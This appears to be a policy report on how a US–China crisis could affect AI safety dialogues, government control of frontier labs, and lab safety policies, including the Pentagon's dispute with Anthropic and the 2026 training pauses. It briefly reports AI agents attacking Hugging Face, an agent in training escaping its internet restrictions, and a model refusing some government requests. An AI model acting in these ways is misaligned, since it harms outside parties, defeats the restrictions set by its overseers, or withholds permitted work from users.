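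Suspicion of spying ended the US–China laboratory exchanges. From the mid-1990s, American nuclear weapons laboratories worked with their Chinese counterparts on protecting nuclear material and verifying arms-control agreements. In July 1998 they demonstrated protective equipment together in Beijing. A congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox then investigated Chinese espionage. In its public report, released in May 1999, the committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs, and the exchanges ended. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade that month would have made them hard to continue anyway.

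The laboratories never resumed the exchanges in their old form. Some cooperation on nuclear security returned in the following decade, and in 2016 a training centre built with American help opened near Beijing. Nobody can show that the lost contacts would have changed China's nuclear policy, but losing them interrupted practical work to protect bomb material from theft. The US academy's dialogue with Chinese nuclear weapons experts, which dates from 1988, outlasted the affair. It consists mainly of discussion, so congressional investigators have much less reason to worry about it than about visits to a weapons laboratory.

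CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had formal links with Soviet science from 1967 and kept them through the invasions of Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. Two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, CERN's member states suspended Russia's observer status. In December 2023 they voted to let the cooperation agreement with Russia expire, and it ended on 30 November 2024 (CERN, 2023). The process took 33 months, partly because the experiments needed Russian staff and equipment.

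CERN's break with Russia affected about 500 scientists, around 90 of whom kept working at CERN through institutes outside Russia, according to The Moscow Times' *Some 500 Scientists to Be Impacted* (2024). CERN also had to replace planned Russian contributions, including equipment worth about 50 million Swiss francs. Russia's foreign ministry called the decision politically motivated, and there is no sign that it changed Russian policy on the war.

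CERN kept one link, with an international institute at Dubna, near Moscow, but allowed only existing projects to continue. Physics Today's *With no end in sight for the war in Ukraine* (2024) describes supporters of the link who want a channel for the future and critics who point to the institute's ties with Russian military suppliers. It also quotes Gerson Sher, who spent half a century promoting scientific cooperation with the Soviet Union and its successors. He supported the break with Russia because this was a hot war, and expected relationships to resume when it ended.

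### The AI channels in 2026

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) most resemble Pugwash. Two Chinese and two Western scientists started them in October 2023: Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. The group met in Oxford that year, in Beijing and Venice in 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, and issued a joint statement each time.

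The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London in April 2026. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the meeting's warning that groups with little technical skill could gain some state-level cyberattack abilities within a year. The participants asked governments to commit to working together to prevent such attacks. It is hard to link any of the five statements to a particular decision by either government.

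A think-tank dialogue has a better claim to have influenced policy. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy have brought experts together to discuss AI in national security. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) says the meetings helped prepare the official talks in Geneva in May 2024. The meetings continued after the official talks lapsed, and in 2026 Brookings published a report on AI risks from terrorists and other non-state groups.

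Scientists from both countries also write together. Chinese scientists were among the advisers to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which Bengio chaired. Others helped steer the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which came out of a conference in May. Joint papers need less travel than conferences, so they could continue longer in a crisis if scientists could still exchange drafts and be named as co-authors.

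In September, shortly before Xi's visit to Washington, Chinese think tanks and technology companies held informal talks with American counterparts. Participants said that both sides feared losing control of very powerful systems (Olcott, Leahy, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *لماذا تختلف أمريكا والصين حول مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي؟*). The talks also showed how easily politics can sour such contacts. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua, whose institute took part, was disappointed by an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that tied a slowdown in AI to keeping America's lead over China. She thought it left less room for cooperation than Chinese experts had expected.

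These channels were therefore active in 2026, and the Brookings–Tsinghua meetings had continued through more than two years without official AI talks, though a gap in official talks is not a military crisis. IDAIS was founded after the Pelosi visit and the balloon incident, so it hasn't been through even crises of that size.

### Travel limits and research security

Chinese companies have found it harder to send AI staff abroad. In March 2025, employees of the Chinese lab DeepSeek began handing over their passports, and Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs against travel to the United States (The Next Web, *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms*). Bloomberg reported that by May 2026, people doing advanced AI work at private companies such as Alibaba needed official approval for foreign trips (relayed in Nusca, 2026, *China restricts travel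 for top AI talent*). Outbound investment rules that took effect in July also restrict sending technical staff abroad (Australian Institute of International Affairs, *Why Open Societies Need an AI Talent Strategy*).

China's new exit rules, in force since 15 September 2026, may matter more in a crisis. Officials can now stop a citizen from leaving who has broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that may endanger national technological security. *China's new exit and entry regulation* (Zhou, 2026) notes that this ban has no fixed time limit. Officials can also ban people from leaving for six months to three years for illegal acts abroad that endanger national security or interests, and *HRIC Weekly Brief* (Human Rights in China, 2026) notes that an embassy may verify those acts. An engineer who described an unpublished training method at a safety workshop could reasonably worry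 about both provisions.

University scientists were still travelling abroad in spring 2026. Yao and Zhang went to London in April, and another Tsinghua professor, Xue Lan, spoke on Capitol Hill that month at an event on existential risk chaired by Senator Bernie Sanders (Institute for AI International Governance's *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026)). But these trips came before the exit rules, and the Chinese government could, at short notice, require professors to get similar approval.

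On the American side, a 2020 presidential proclamation bars entry to many Chinese graduate students and researchers who have ties to institutions that support China's military. When the two governments renewed their science agreement in December 2024, they limited it to basic research and excluded critical and emerging technologies. Under US law, giving controlled technical information to a foreign national can count as an export, even in a conversation inside the United States, though published research is exempt. In March 2025 the US also put export restrictions on the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had helped host IDAIS a year earlier.

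These rules respond to a real risk. In 1982, a panel set up by the US academy found that some Soviet exchange visitors had gathered information on assignment. It also found that universities and open scientific exchange accounted for an insignificant part of the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. The second finding may not hold for a dialogue that includes company staff, because much of today's valuable AI knowledge is held by companies rather than universities.

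### How far AI scientists resemble nuclear physicists

Nuclear weapons designers guarded their secrets far more strictly than AI companies do, but arms-control scientists often didn't need them. They could study seismic waves with openly published physics, and a group of Soviet scientists wrote a book on defeating American space weapons using US magazines and rough calculations. Outsiders can study AI models in a similar way when a company publishes the weights, as several Chinese labs do. They can't do this with the newest American models, where the most dangerous behaviour would probably appear first.

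The IDAIS founders all work mainly at universities, so they can discuss how to test a model for deception in general but usually can't say what a frontier lab found last week. The people who know work for competing companies and are bound by confidentiality agreements. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed to stress-test each other's public models in 2026. If two American companies in the same city struggle to agree on testing public models, an American and a Chinese lab would have a much harder time.

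On 8 September 2026 three US government agencies accused six Chinese firms of malicious campaigns to copy American models by training on their outputs. China called the charge groundless (The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). Such an accusation of theft would give a company lawyer good reason to keep American staff away from engineers at those firms. In a military crisis, company researchers would probably have to leave the dialogues before professors did, because of secrecy rules inside the labs.

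Scientists' access to leaders is also uneven. Velikhov accompanied Gorbachev to London in 1984, before Gorbachev took power, and von Hippel traces the opening for the seismic project partly to Velikhov's personal relationship with Gorbachev. Yao has some similar standing, since Xi publicly answered a letter from him in 2024. It is harder to name an AI safety scientist with comparable access to Trump. Heads of companies have that access, but they also have products to sell.

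The comparison with physicists still holds for many useful subjects, because scientists don't need trade secrets to define a serious AI incident, design inspection equipment or compare ways of testing for dangerous biological knowledge. The Center for International Security and Strategy says IDAIS and other unofficial dialogues have already discussed many of the technical issues, and that the main obstacle is political. Company scientists could even put some ideas into practice without persuading a government, as physicists had to, because a lab can adopt a safety test on its own researchers' recommendation.

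### When contacts have lasted

The contacts that survived mostly dealt with a danger that both governments feared. The US National Academy of Sciences cancelled a laser conference over the Soviet Union's treatment of Andrei Sakharov but considered arms control talks too important to drop. AI dialogues would be more likely to survive a crisis if they avoided model performance and concentrated on loss of control or terrorist attacks, where neither country gains from the other's failure.

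Having little for a government to seize or block also helped. The academies' committee needed only a small group of people and a meeting room, whereas CERN moved people, money and equipment across borders for decades, and the laboratory exchanges took visitors into weapons institutes. The seismic project is an exception, since it involved equipment near a secret test site, but it had the Soviet leader's support and private money on the American side.

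Meetings needed official permission everywhere, even those that the Americans considered private. Beijing would be more likely to grant it if the participants could give Chinese leaders useful reports. The drawback is that delegates vetted by a party committee may repeat official positions. The Soviet case suggests that such delegates can still change minds when they have a leader's trust.

None of these dialogues had to survive open fighting between the participating countries, since the US and the Soviet Union avoided it throughout the Cold War. The war in Ukraine ended Russia's cooperation with CERN even though none of CERN's full member states was fighting. In a quarantine or a short blockade, the existing AI dialogues would probably continue by video call and in small meetings in places such as Singapore, so the illustrative 0.7 chance of failure seems too high. If American and Chinese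 forces were fighting each other, 0.7 would be too low for at least the first months.

The organisers could prepare for the milder cases now. A foundation could set aside a year's travel money that doesn't depend on either government. Participants could agree on a neutral meeting place and a few subjects they would keep discussing and, while relations allow, ask officials on both sides whether they would object. They could also keep a current list of contacts at each university and lab. The Americans and Soviets at Andover had the advantage of already being together when the blockade began.

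## How governments could take control of frontier labs

The secrecy that would pull company researchers out of the unofficial dialogues would also threaten independent oversight, because evaluators could lose the access they need to test models. A government facing war might want the newest models for itself, and it has several ways to get them without buying or seizing a company.

### From declared threat to closed doors

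The Danish political scientist Ole Wæver introduced the term securitization in a 1995 essay and developed it with Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde in their 1998 book *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. On their account, someone in authority tries to turn a subject into a security matter by presenting it as a threat to the survival of something people value, usually the state, and claiming that ordinary rules can't deal with it. The attempt succeeds only if the relevant audience accepts the claim. That audience might be voters, legislators or judges, depending on the country and the subject. If they accept it, leaders can use powers and secrecy that people would otherwise resist.

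The theory can apply to real emergencies, such as a blockade of Taiwan. It describes what leaders can do once people agree that there is an emergency. Some critics, such as the French scholar Didier Bigo, think the theory gives too much weight to dramatic announcements and too little to the daily routines of security officials. A frontier lab could move into the defence establishment through a presidential speech or through a long series of contracts and clearances that few people notice.

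In a blockade, the president might declare that the country will lose the war if it loses its lead in AI. Government departments would use emergency powers to claim computing time, staff and models. Once military plans depended on those models, officials would classify details of how the models work and where they fail. People without security clearances would lose access to this information, even if nobody had set out to exclude them. Outside critics would then know less about what the lab was doing and find it harder to challenge the next restriction.

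The government could stop at several points short of ownership.

| Form of control | What the lab would have to do | Main limit in US law | What outsiders would lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority order | Serve the government before other customers | The lab may refuse orders for things it doesn't supply | Little at first |
| Exclusive contract | Reserve its best model for the government | The lab has to agree | Access to that model |
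| Classification | Keep some research and test results secret | Covers only information the government owns, controls or commissions | Published results, and the work of uncleared staff |
| Forced cooperation | Share staff, compute or methods with rival labs | No clear power to compel it | The chance to compare competing labs |
| Nationalization | Give up ownership | Needs an act of Congress and compensation | Whatever the government chose to close |

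In a crisis, governments seem most likely to combine exclusive contracts with classification. This requires no new law, the lab's owners would get paid, and managers could present the arrangement as patriotism.

### What American law allows

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before others. It also lets the president direct how scarce materials and facilities are used. In March 2020 President Trump used the act to make General Motors produce ventilators. A president could use a similar order to claim a lab's computing capacity for military work.

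It is less clear that the act could force a lab to change its model. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a company may reject an order for something it doesn't supply, or from a buyer who won't meet its usual terms of sale. A lab could argue that a model without its safety training is a product it doesn't make. The government would have a better case if it wanted an existing model and objected only to the conditions in the contract. Congress must also periodically renew most of the act's powers, and it could add conditions each time. The act can support oversight too. President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, which Trump later revoked, used the act's information-gathering powers to make labs report safety test results for their largest models.

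The act gives competitors some protection from antitrust law if they join a government-approved cooperation agreement, but joining is voluntary. A government that wanted rival labs to pool their work would probably have to pressure them, for example by giving scarce chips only to labs that joined.

Emergency economic powers mostly cover foreign dealings. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets the president declare an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad and then block dealings in which foreigners have an interest. He could use it to cut a lab off from Chinese customers or investors, but it gives him no general authority to run an American company. Courts have enforced some limits on its use. In 2020 federal judges stopped Trump from using it against the video app TikTok, partly because the law exempts information and informational materials. In February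 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that it doesn't authorise tariffs.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government withhold a patent and forbid the inventor to disclose the invention. A secrecy order normally lasts a year, and officials can renew it. In wartime, it lasts until a year after the fighting ends. About 6,000 orders have been in force in recent years. This power would have little effect on frontier labs because they rarely need patents for their most valuable training methods and can keep those methods secret instead.

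Ordinary classification matters more, but a lab that took no government money could in principle keep publishing, because AI research is not automatically secret. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, treats nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen. A defence contract would remove much of the lab's freedom to publish.

Nationalization faces the highest barrier. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him within two months because Congress had not given him that power. Presidents have succeeded when a statute authorized them to act, as when Woodrow Wilson took over the railways in December 1917. Older laws still in force let the government take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders, but they were written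 for factories, and whether they would cover a data centre or a set of model weights is unclear. Congress could settle that question within a few days during a war over Taiwan.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The closest real test of government control over a frontier lab began as a contract dispute. American intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

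That autumn the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, arguing that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Otherwise, Hegseth said, he would either label the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide its services without the restrictions. He was threatening to treat the same company either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

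Amodei refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal designations followed in early March under two laws. The Pentagon never issued an order under the Defense Production Act, so the courts haven't decided whether such an order would have been legal.

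Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because each law has its own route to review. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. Her case concerned Section 3252, which covers the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a military system. The Pentagon had first claimed that Anthropic might disable Claude during an operation, but Lin found that the company could not reach a model once the military had installed it, and that the government had since stopped relying on the claim. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced the measures. The memo's author, Under Secretary Emil Michael, emailed Amodei the day after Hegseth signed the designation to say they were "very close" to a deal.

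Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Section 3252 did not allow Hegseth to order every defence contractor to boycott the company. Anthropic had estimated that the measures would cost it billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. Under the ruling, the Pentagon could still lawfully end its own contracts with Anthropic.

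The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, was more sympathetic to the government. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case went on. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a fairly contained financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it ruled two to one for the Pentagon.

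The second law, Section 4713, covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a system. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority relied on this broader wording and left Lin's reading of Section 3252 unchanged. The judges accepted that Anthropic probably had "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). They resolved ambiguities in the government's favour because national security was at stake. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson read this law, too, as requiring malicious intent (Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

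The two courts also drew different conclusions from similar facts. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Lin noted that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, and saw no sign that the agency suspected malice. The majority in Washington treated Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency, apparently the same episode, as evidence that it might fail soldiers during an operation.

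On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreigners into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government filed its opposition on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The petition was still pending two days later, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. For now, the designation under Section 3252 is blocked and the one under Section 4713 stands. The Pentagon can keep Anthropic's products out of its own contracts, but other agencies may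 use them.

The dispute only partly fits the theory of securitization. Officials declared a threat and used exceptional powers, but one court rejected the claim, and the lawsuits made public many emails that would otherwise have stayed private. The government also still wanted Anthropic's technology. In April, while the government was defending the ban in court, officials met Amodei to discuss Anthropic's new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

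In a Taiwan crisis, the courts would probably offer a lab less protection. The first court order against the government took 27 days and the full ruling took six months, longer than some blockades might last. The conflict the D.C. Circuit cited in April was also much smaller than a war with China would be. If the September ruling stands, the government could also argue that training a model to refuse dangerous tasks is a supply chain risk, whatever the developer's reasons, and most labs train their models to refuse something.

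### A Manhattan Project for AI

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. It called for long-term contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies, and for the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act. The commission advises Congress, and its recommendations aren't binding.

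The Manhattan Project shows that such a programme need not nationalize the labs. The US Army owned the main sites where it made the atomic bomb, but companies such as DuPont and universities such as the University of California ran them under contract. An AI version would depend on companies even more, because the government would find it far easier to take over part of the existing capacity than to build its own. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or a few tens of billions in today's money, a small fraction of one year's spending on AI data centres.

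Rendall and colleagues argue against racing to AGI because the United States might lose the race, provoke a war or lose control of the AI it built. They also see little sign so far that China is determined to reach superintelligence first. A national programme could start the race it was meant to win if Beijing responded with one of its own.

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It is a task force, not a research laboratory, as Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* explains. It has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. Its other leaders are the heads of the Federal Trade Commission and the federal personnel office, and Emil Michael, whose memo set out the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces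 “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, its charter includes reviewing how the government learns of AI breaches and hacks, and recommending better responses under existing powers.

The force has no announced authority over labs, so it is weak evidence of a coming takeover. In a crisis, though, it would give the president a group in which intelligence and defence officials already dealt with the companies. Clayton treats speed as a safety measure. "The risk of not being first is high," he said, adding that being first would make it easier to deal with risks from adversaries (Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026)). An official who holds that view would find it hard to accept an evaluator's advice to wait.

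### The Chinese party-state and its labs

China's government already has tools it could use to take control of frontier labs. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a 2010 law on defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian resources. Companies must accommodate Communist Party organisations among their staff. In 2021 a state-backed investor took a 1% stake in ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and one of its three board seats.

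Informal pressure may be even more effective. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of Alibaba, criticised Chinese financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks they had stopped his payments company, Ant Group, from holding what would have been the largest share sale ever. Anthropic also suffered for criticising officials, but unlike Ant it could take its case to independent judges.

Beijing could also gain leverage over Chinese labs from a proposed ban on using foreign foundries, which the Council on Foreign Relations describes as part of tighter controls on home-grown AI. If regulators adopt the ban, the labs will depend more on domestic chipmakers, and the state could steer a lab by rationing its supply of scarce chips, without giving it a formal order.

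A government can control AI labs without merging them into a single national project. In China, Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI still compete, and several still publish their model weights. A crisis could quickly end that publication. The change inside China might be small, because independent oversight of Chinese labs was weaker to begin with, but the rest of the world would lose one of its few ways to check Chinese models.

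### What evaluators and staff would lose

Classified work already leaves very little for outsiders to examine. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the version of Claude for national security users records risk scores for the requests it receives, but that Anthropic can't see the scores, the requests or how the military uses the model. The company's usage limits are contractual promises that it has no technical means of enforcing. The Pentagon and cloud providers test each new version without Anthropic's supervision. An outside evaluator without a contract would normally know nothing about how the model behaves on secret networks, since even its developer knows very little.

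Embedded evaluators, who work inside a lab and see models before release, would keep their access longer if they already had security clearances. Few could get them in time. The Pentagon took 18 months to vet Anthropic for its top-secret facility clearance. The government could speed this up in a war, but it would probably clear the people building the systems before those checking them. Cleared evaluators would also need official permission to publish anything drawn from classified work, so if they found a fault, they might be able to report it only to the agency that wanted the model.

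Public safety reports, in which labs describe a new model's dangerous abilities and how they tested it, would probably continue for ordinary products but shrink for the most capable ones. A list of ways to make a model misbehave is useful to an enemy, so officials would have a legitimate reason to classify it. Officials can also abuse this reason, as in 1947, when an official of the US Atomic Energy Commission told colleagues to keep documents about experiments on humans secret if they might have a bad effect on public opinion or lead to lawsuits.

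Non-citizens can't normally hold US security clearances, and the limited exception doesn't cover top-secret material. Requiring clearances would therefore exclude a large part of the AI workforce. In a 2022 sample of authors at a leading AI conference, the think tank MacroPolo found that about 38% of the top researchers at American institutions had done their first degree in China, slightly more than had done it in the United States. Some of them are now citizens, but many of the rest would have to leave sensitive projects, including safety projects. The US has lost talent this way before. In 1950 it withdrew the clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist in California whom the FBI suspected of Communist ties. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile programme.

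Under government control, employees who saw something dangerous would have fewer people to tell. An employee of a private lab who talks to a journalist usually risks dismissal or a lawsuit, but someone who disclosed classified information could go to prison. Employees could still legally report concerns to inspectors general and the congressional intelligence committees, but this would help only if officials acted on what they heard. In July 1945, the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues on the Manhattan Project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the atomic bomb until Japan had been offered surrender terms and refused them. They sent it through official channels, and Truman probably did not see it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

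The illustrative 0.7 chance of failure used earlier seems about right for independent oversight during a months-long blockade. It looks too high for a short quarantine, because contracts and classification reviews take time and the courts would still work normally. If the two countries were at war, public evaluation of the newest American models would very probably stop.

### The case for state control

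Supporters of state control reasonably point out that voters can remove a president but not the head of a lab. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), speaking for a think tank close to the Trump administration, objected that the August court decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". Commanders do need to know in advance whether a system will work. Amodei has said that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

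State control might also make the labs safer. Governments can provide counterintelligence, guarded sites and background checks that companies can't easily match. The US Navy has operated nuclear reactors since the 1950s, under great secrecy, and reports that it has never had a reactor accident. One office is responsible for the reactors throughout their lives and has the technical staff to overrule contractors. If a similar office ran AI development, a lab would no longer have to worry about losing customers to a domestic rival because of a delay.

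A treaty might be easier to enforce as well. A government that controlled its labs could order them to stop, and inspectors would have fewer sites to visit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors live beside an American plant in Utah. Military control of a site therefore doesn't rule out inspection if both leaders want it.

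These benefits depend heavily on the government's goals. The Navy wants reactors that don't endanger its crews, and it has no reason to accept a more dangerous reactor to finish a few months sooner. A government racing China to develop AI would have a reason to accept more danger to finish sooner. State control would end competition between American companies but could intensify competition with China. It would also put the developer, the main customer and the safety inspector under the same president. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until 1974, when Congress split it up, largely because critics thought the two jobs conflicted.

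Some evidence could show which effect is stronger before a crisis. The case for state control will improve if outside testers gain access to models on classified networks and the government delays a deployment because of what they find. It will weaken if officials use a model despite a failed test, or keep the result from Congress. An early sign will be whether the Super Intelligence Force's report recommends a role for independent evaluators or leaves checking to the agencies that use the models. It would also help to know whether labs with large defence contracts spend more or less on safety research than before, and whether they still compete to release models first. A treaty would be more plausible if the government let foreign experts watch even a limited test at a site under its control.

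### Protections to write in advance

Congress could start by creating a group of evaluators who already hold clearances and have a legal right to enter any lab doing classified AI work. In 1988 it created a similar body, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, to examine plants that make nuclear weapons. The board's staff can inspect secret sites, and it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary has to answer publicly. It can't shut a plant, and an AI version probably couldn't shut a lab, but officials would find it harder to claim that nobody had warned them.

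Lawmakers could attach conditions to the Defense Production Act the next time they renew it. They could make any order to a frontier lab expire after 60 days unless Congress extended it, and require the lab to keep running its safety tests while the order was in force. They could also require the government to publish an unclassified summary of any serious failure within a fixed time. Finally, they could give employees, including non-citizens who had lost access to a project, a protected way to reach a congressional committee with cleared technical staff.

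In the Anthropic case, the D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had skipped steps the law required before a designation, but treated the failure as harmless because following them wouldn't have changed the decision. A court could excuse a failure to consult evaluators for the same reason. A safer law would state that an order lapses automatically if the evaluators haven't had access, so that a judge wouldn't have to guess what the government would have done.

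Without waiting for Congress, labs could write evaluators' access into defence contracts now, while the government wants their models and has other suppliers to turn to if talks go badly. They could also pay for some safety researchers to get security clearances in advance. Anthropic's experience suggests that a lab asking for such contract terms alone would take a considerable risk, so several would have to ask together, after their lawyers had checked that antitrust law allowed it.

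## How a crisis could suspend safety rules and pauses

An evaluator can report a dangerous fault in a model, but some rule or promise then has to make the lab hold the model back. In late 2026 the strictest promises came from the labs themselves, and several depended on what rival labs were doing. Laws applied regardless of what rivals did, but they left out much military work.

### Who can lift each limit

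In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, and dropped its promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, call this the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic argued that if a careful lab paused while others carried on, the labs with the weakest protections would set the pace.

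Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, requires a delay in only two situations. Both concern models that could replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or that help to double the pace of AI progress. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it must delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument, it must delay until its own precautions match theirs.

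The policy has no clause for war, but a war could end both duties because they depend on evidence about competitors. During a blockade, Chinese labs might stop publishing, scientists would travel less, and both governments would classify more information. Anthropic might then be unable to tell whether it was ahead or whether its rivals were careful, and the duty to delay would lapse without anyone voting to change it. The company could still choose to pause.

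One check would remain. If Anthropic went ahead largely because rivals would create the same danger anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, would both have to approve the risk report.

| Restraint | Main duty | Who can suspend or change it | Would a military crisis qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Publish risk reports, and delay the most capable models in two situations | The board, after consulting the trust | Not by itself, but the duty to delay ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
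| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) | Put safeguards in place before releasing high-risk models | OpenAI's leadership | Not by itself, but a rival's release of a high-risk model without comparable safeguards would |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025 version, since revised) | Add protections as models reach set levels of capability | Google | Not by itself, but Google's compliance may depend on whether other developers adopt similar measures |
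| White House accord (September 2026) | Internal controls, outside audits and a board committee | Any company that signed it | It needs no grounds |
| California's frontier AI law | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents | The state, or Congress by overriding it | Partly: it yields to conflicting federal contracts |
| New York's and Illinois's laws | Safety duties for large labs (New York's start on 1 January 2027) | Each state, or Congress by overriding it | Congress could decide that it does |
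| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce the risks of the most capable models | EU legislators | It already excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes |

OpenAI's framework sets stricter conditions than the table shows. Before relaxing a safeguard because of a rival, the company must confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI would struggle to meet these conditions honestly in the first week of a blockade. But the company itself decides whether it has met them, and in August 2026 it said it would rewrite its safety rules.

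The accord is the weakest item. The heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it with OpenAI's president on 29 September, and Microsoft's chief executive attended but did not sign (Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*). Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or single testing method. The accord also sets no limit on how fast a company may develop AI, so a company could race its rivals without breaking any promise in it.

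### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI paused some of its work twice. On 18 August it announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In late September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and uses that involved tools. It said it would resume once it was confident in additional safeguards. As of early December, public reports did not make clear whether it had resumed.

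Anthropic's pause is more recent. Dario Amodei says the company has moved the pretraining of its next model, the long first stage in which it learns from a huge body of data, from November to January (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). He says no incident prompted the delay, which gives the company time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026) and is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*). Smaller-scale research continues, and the company will delay pretraining further if its security isn't good enough by January (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call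 for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026).

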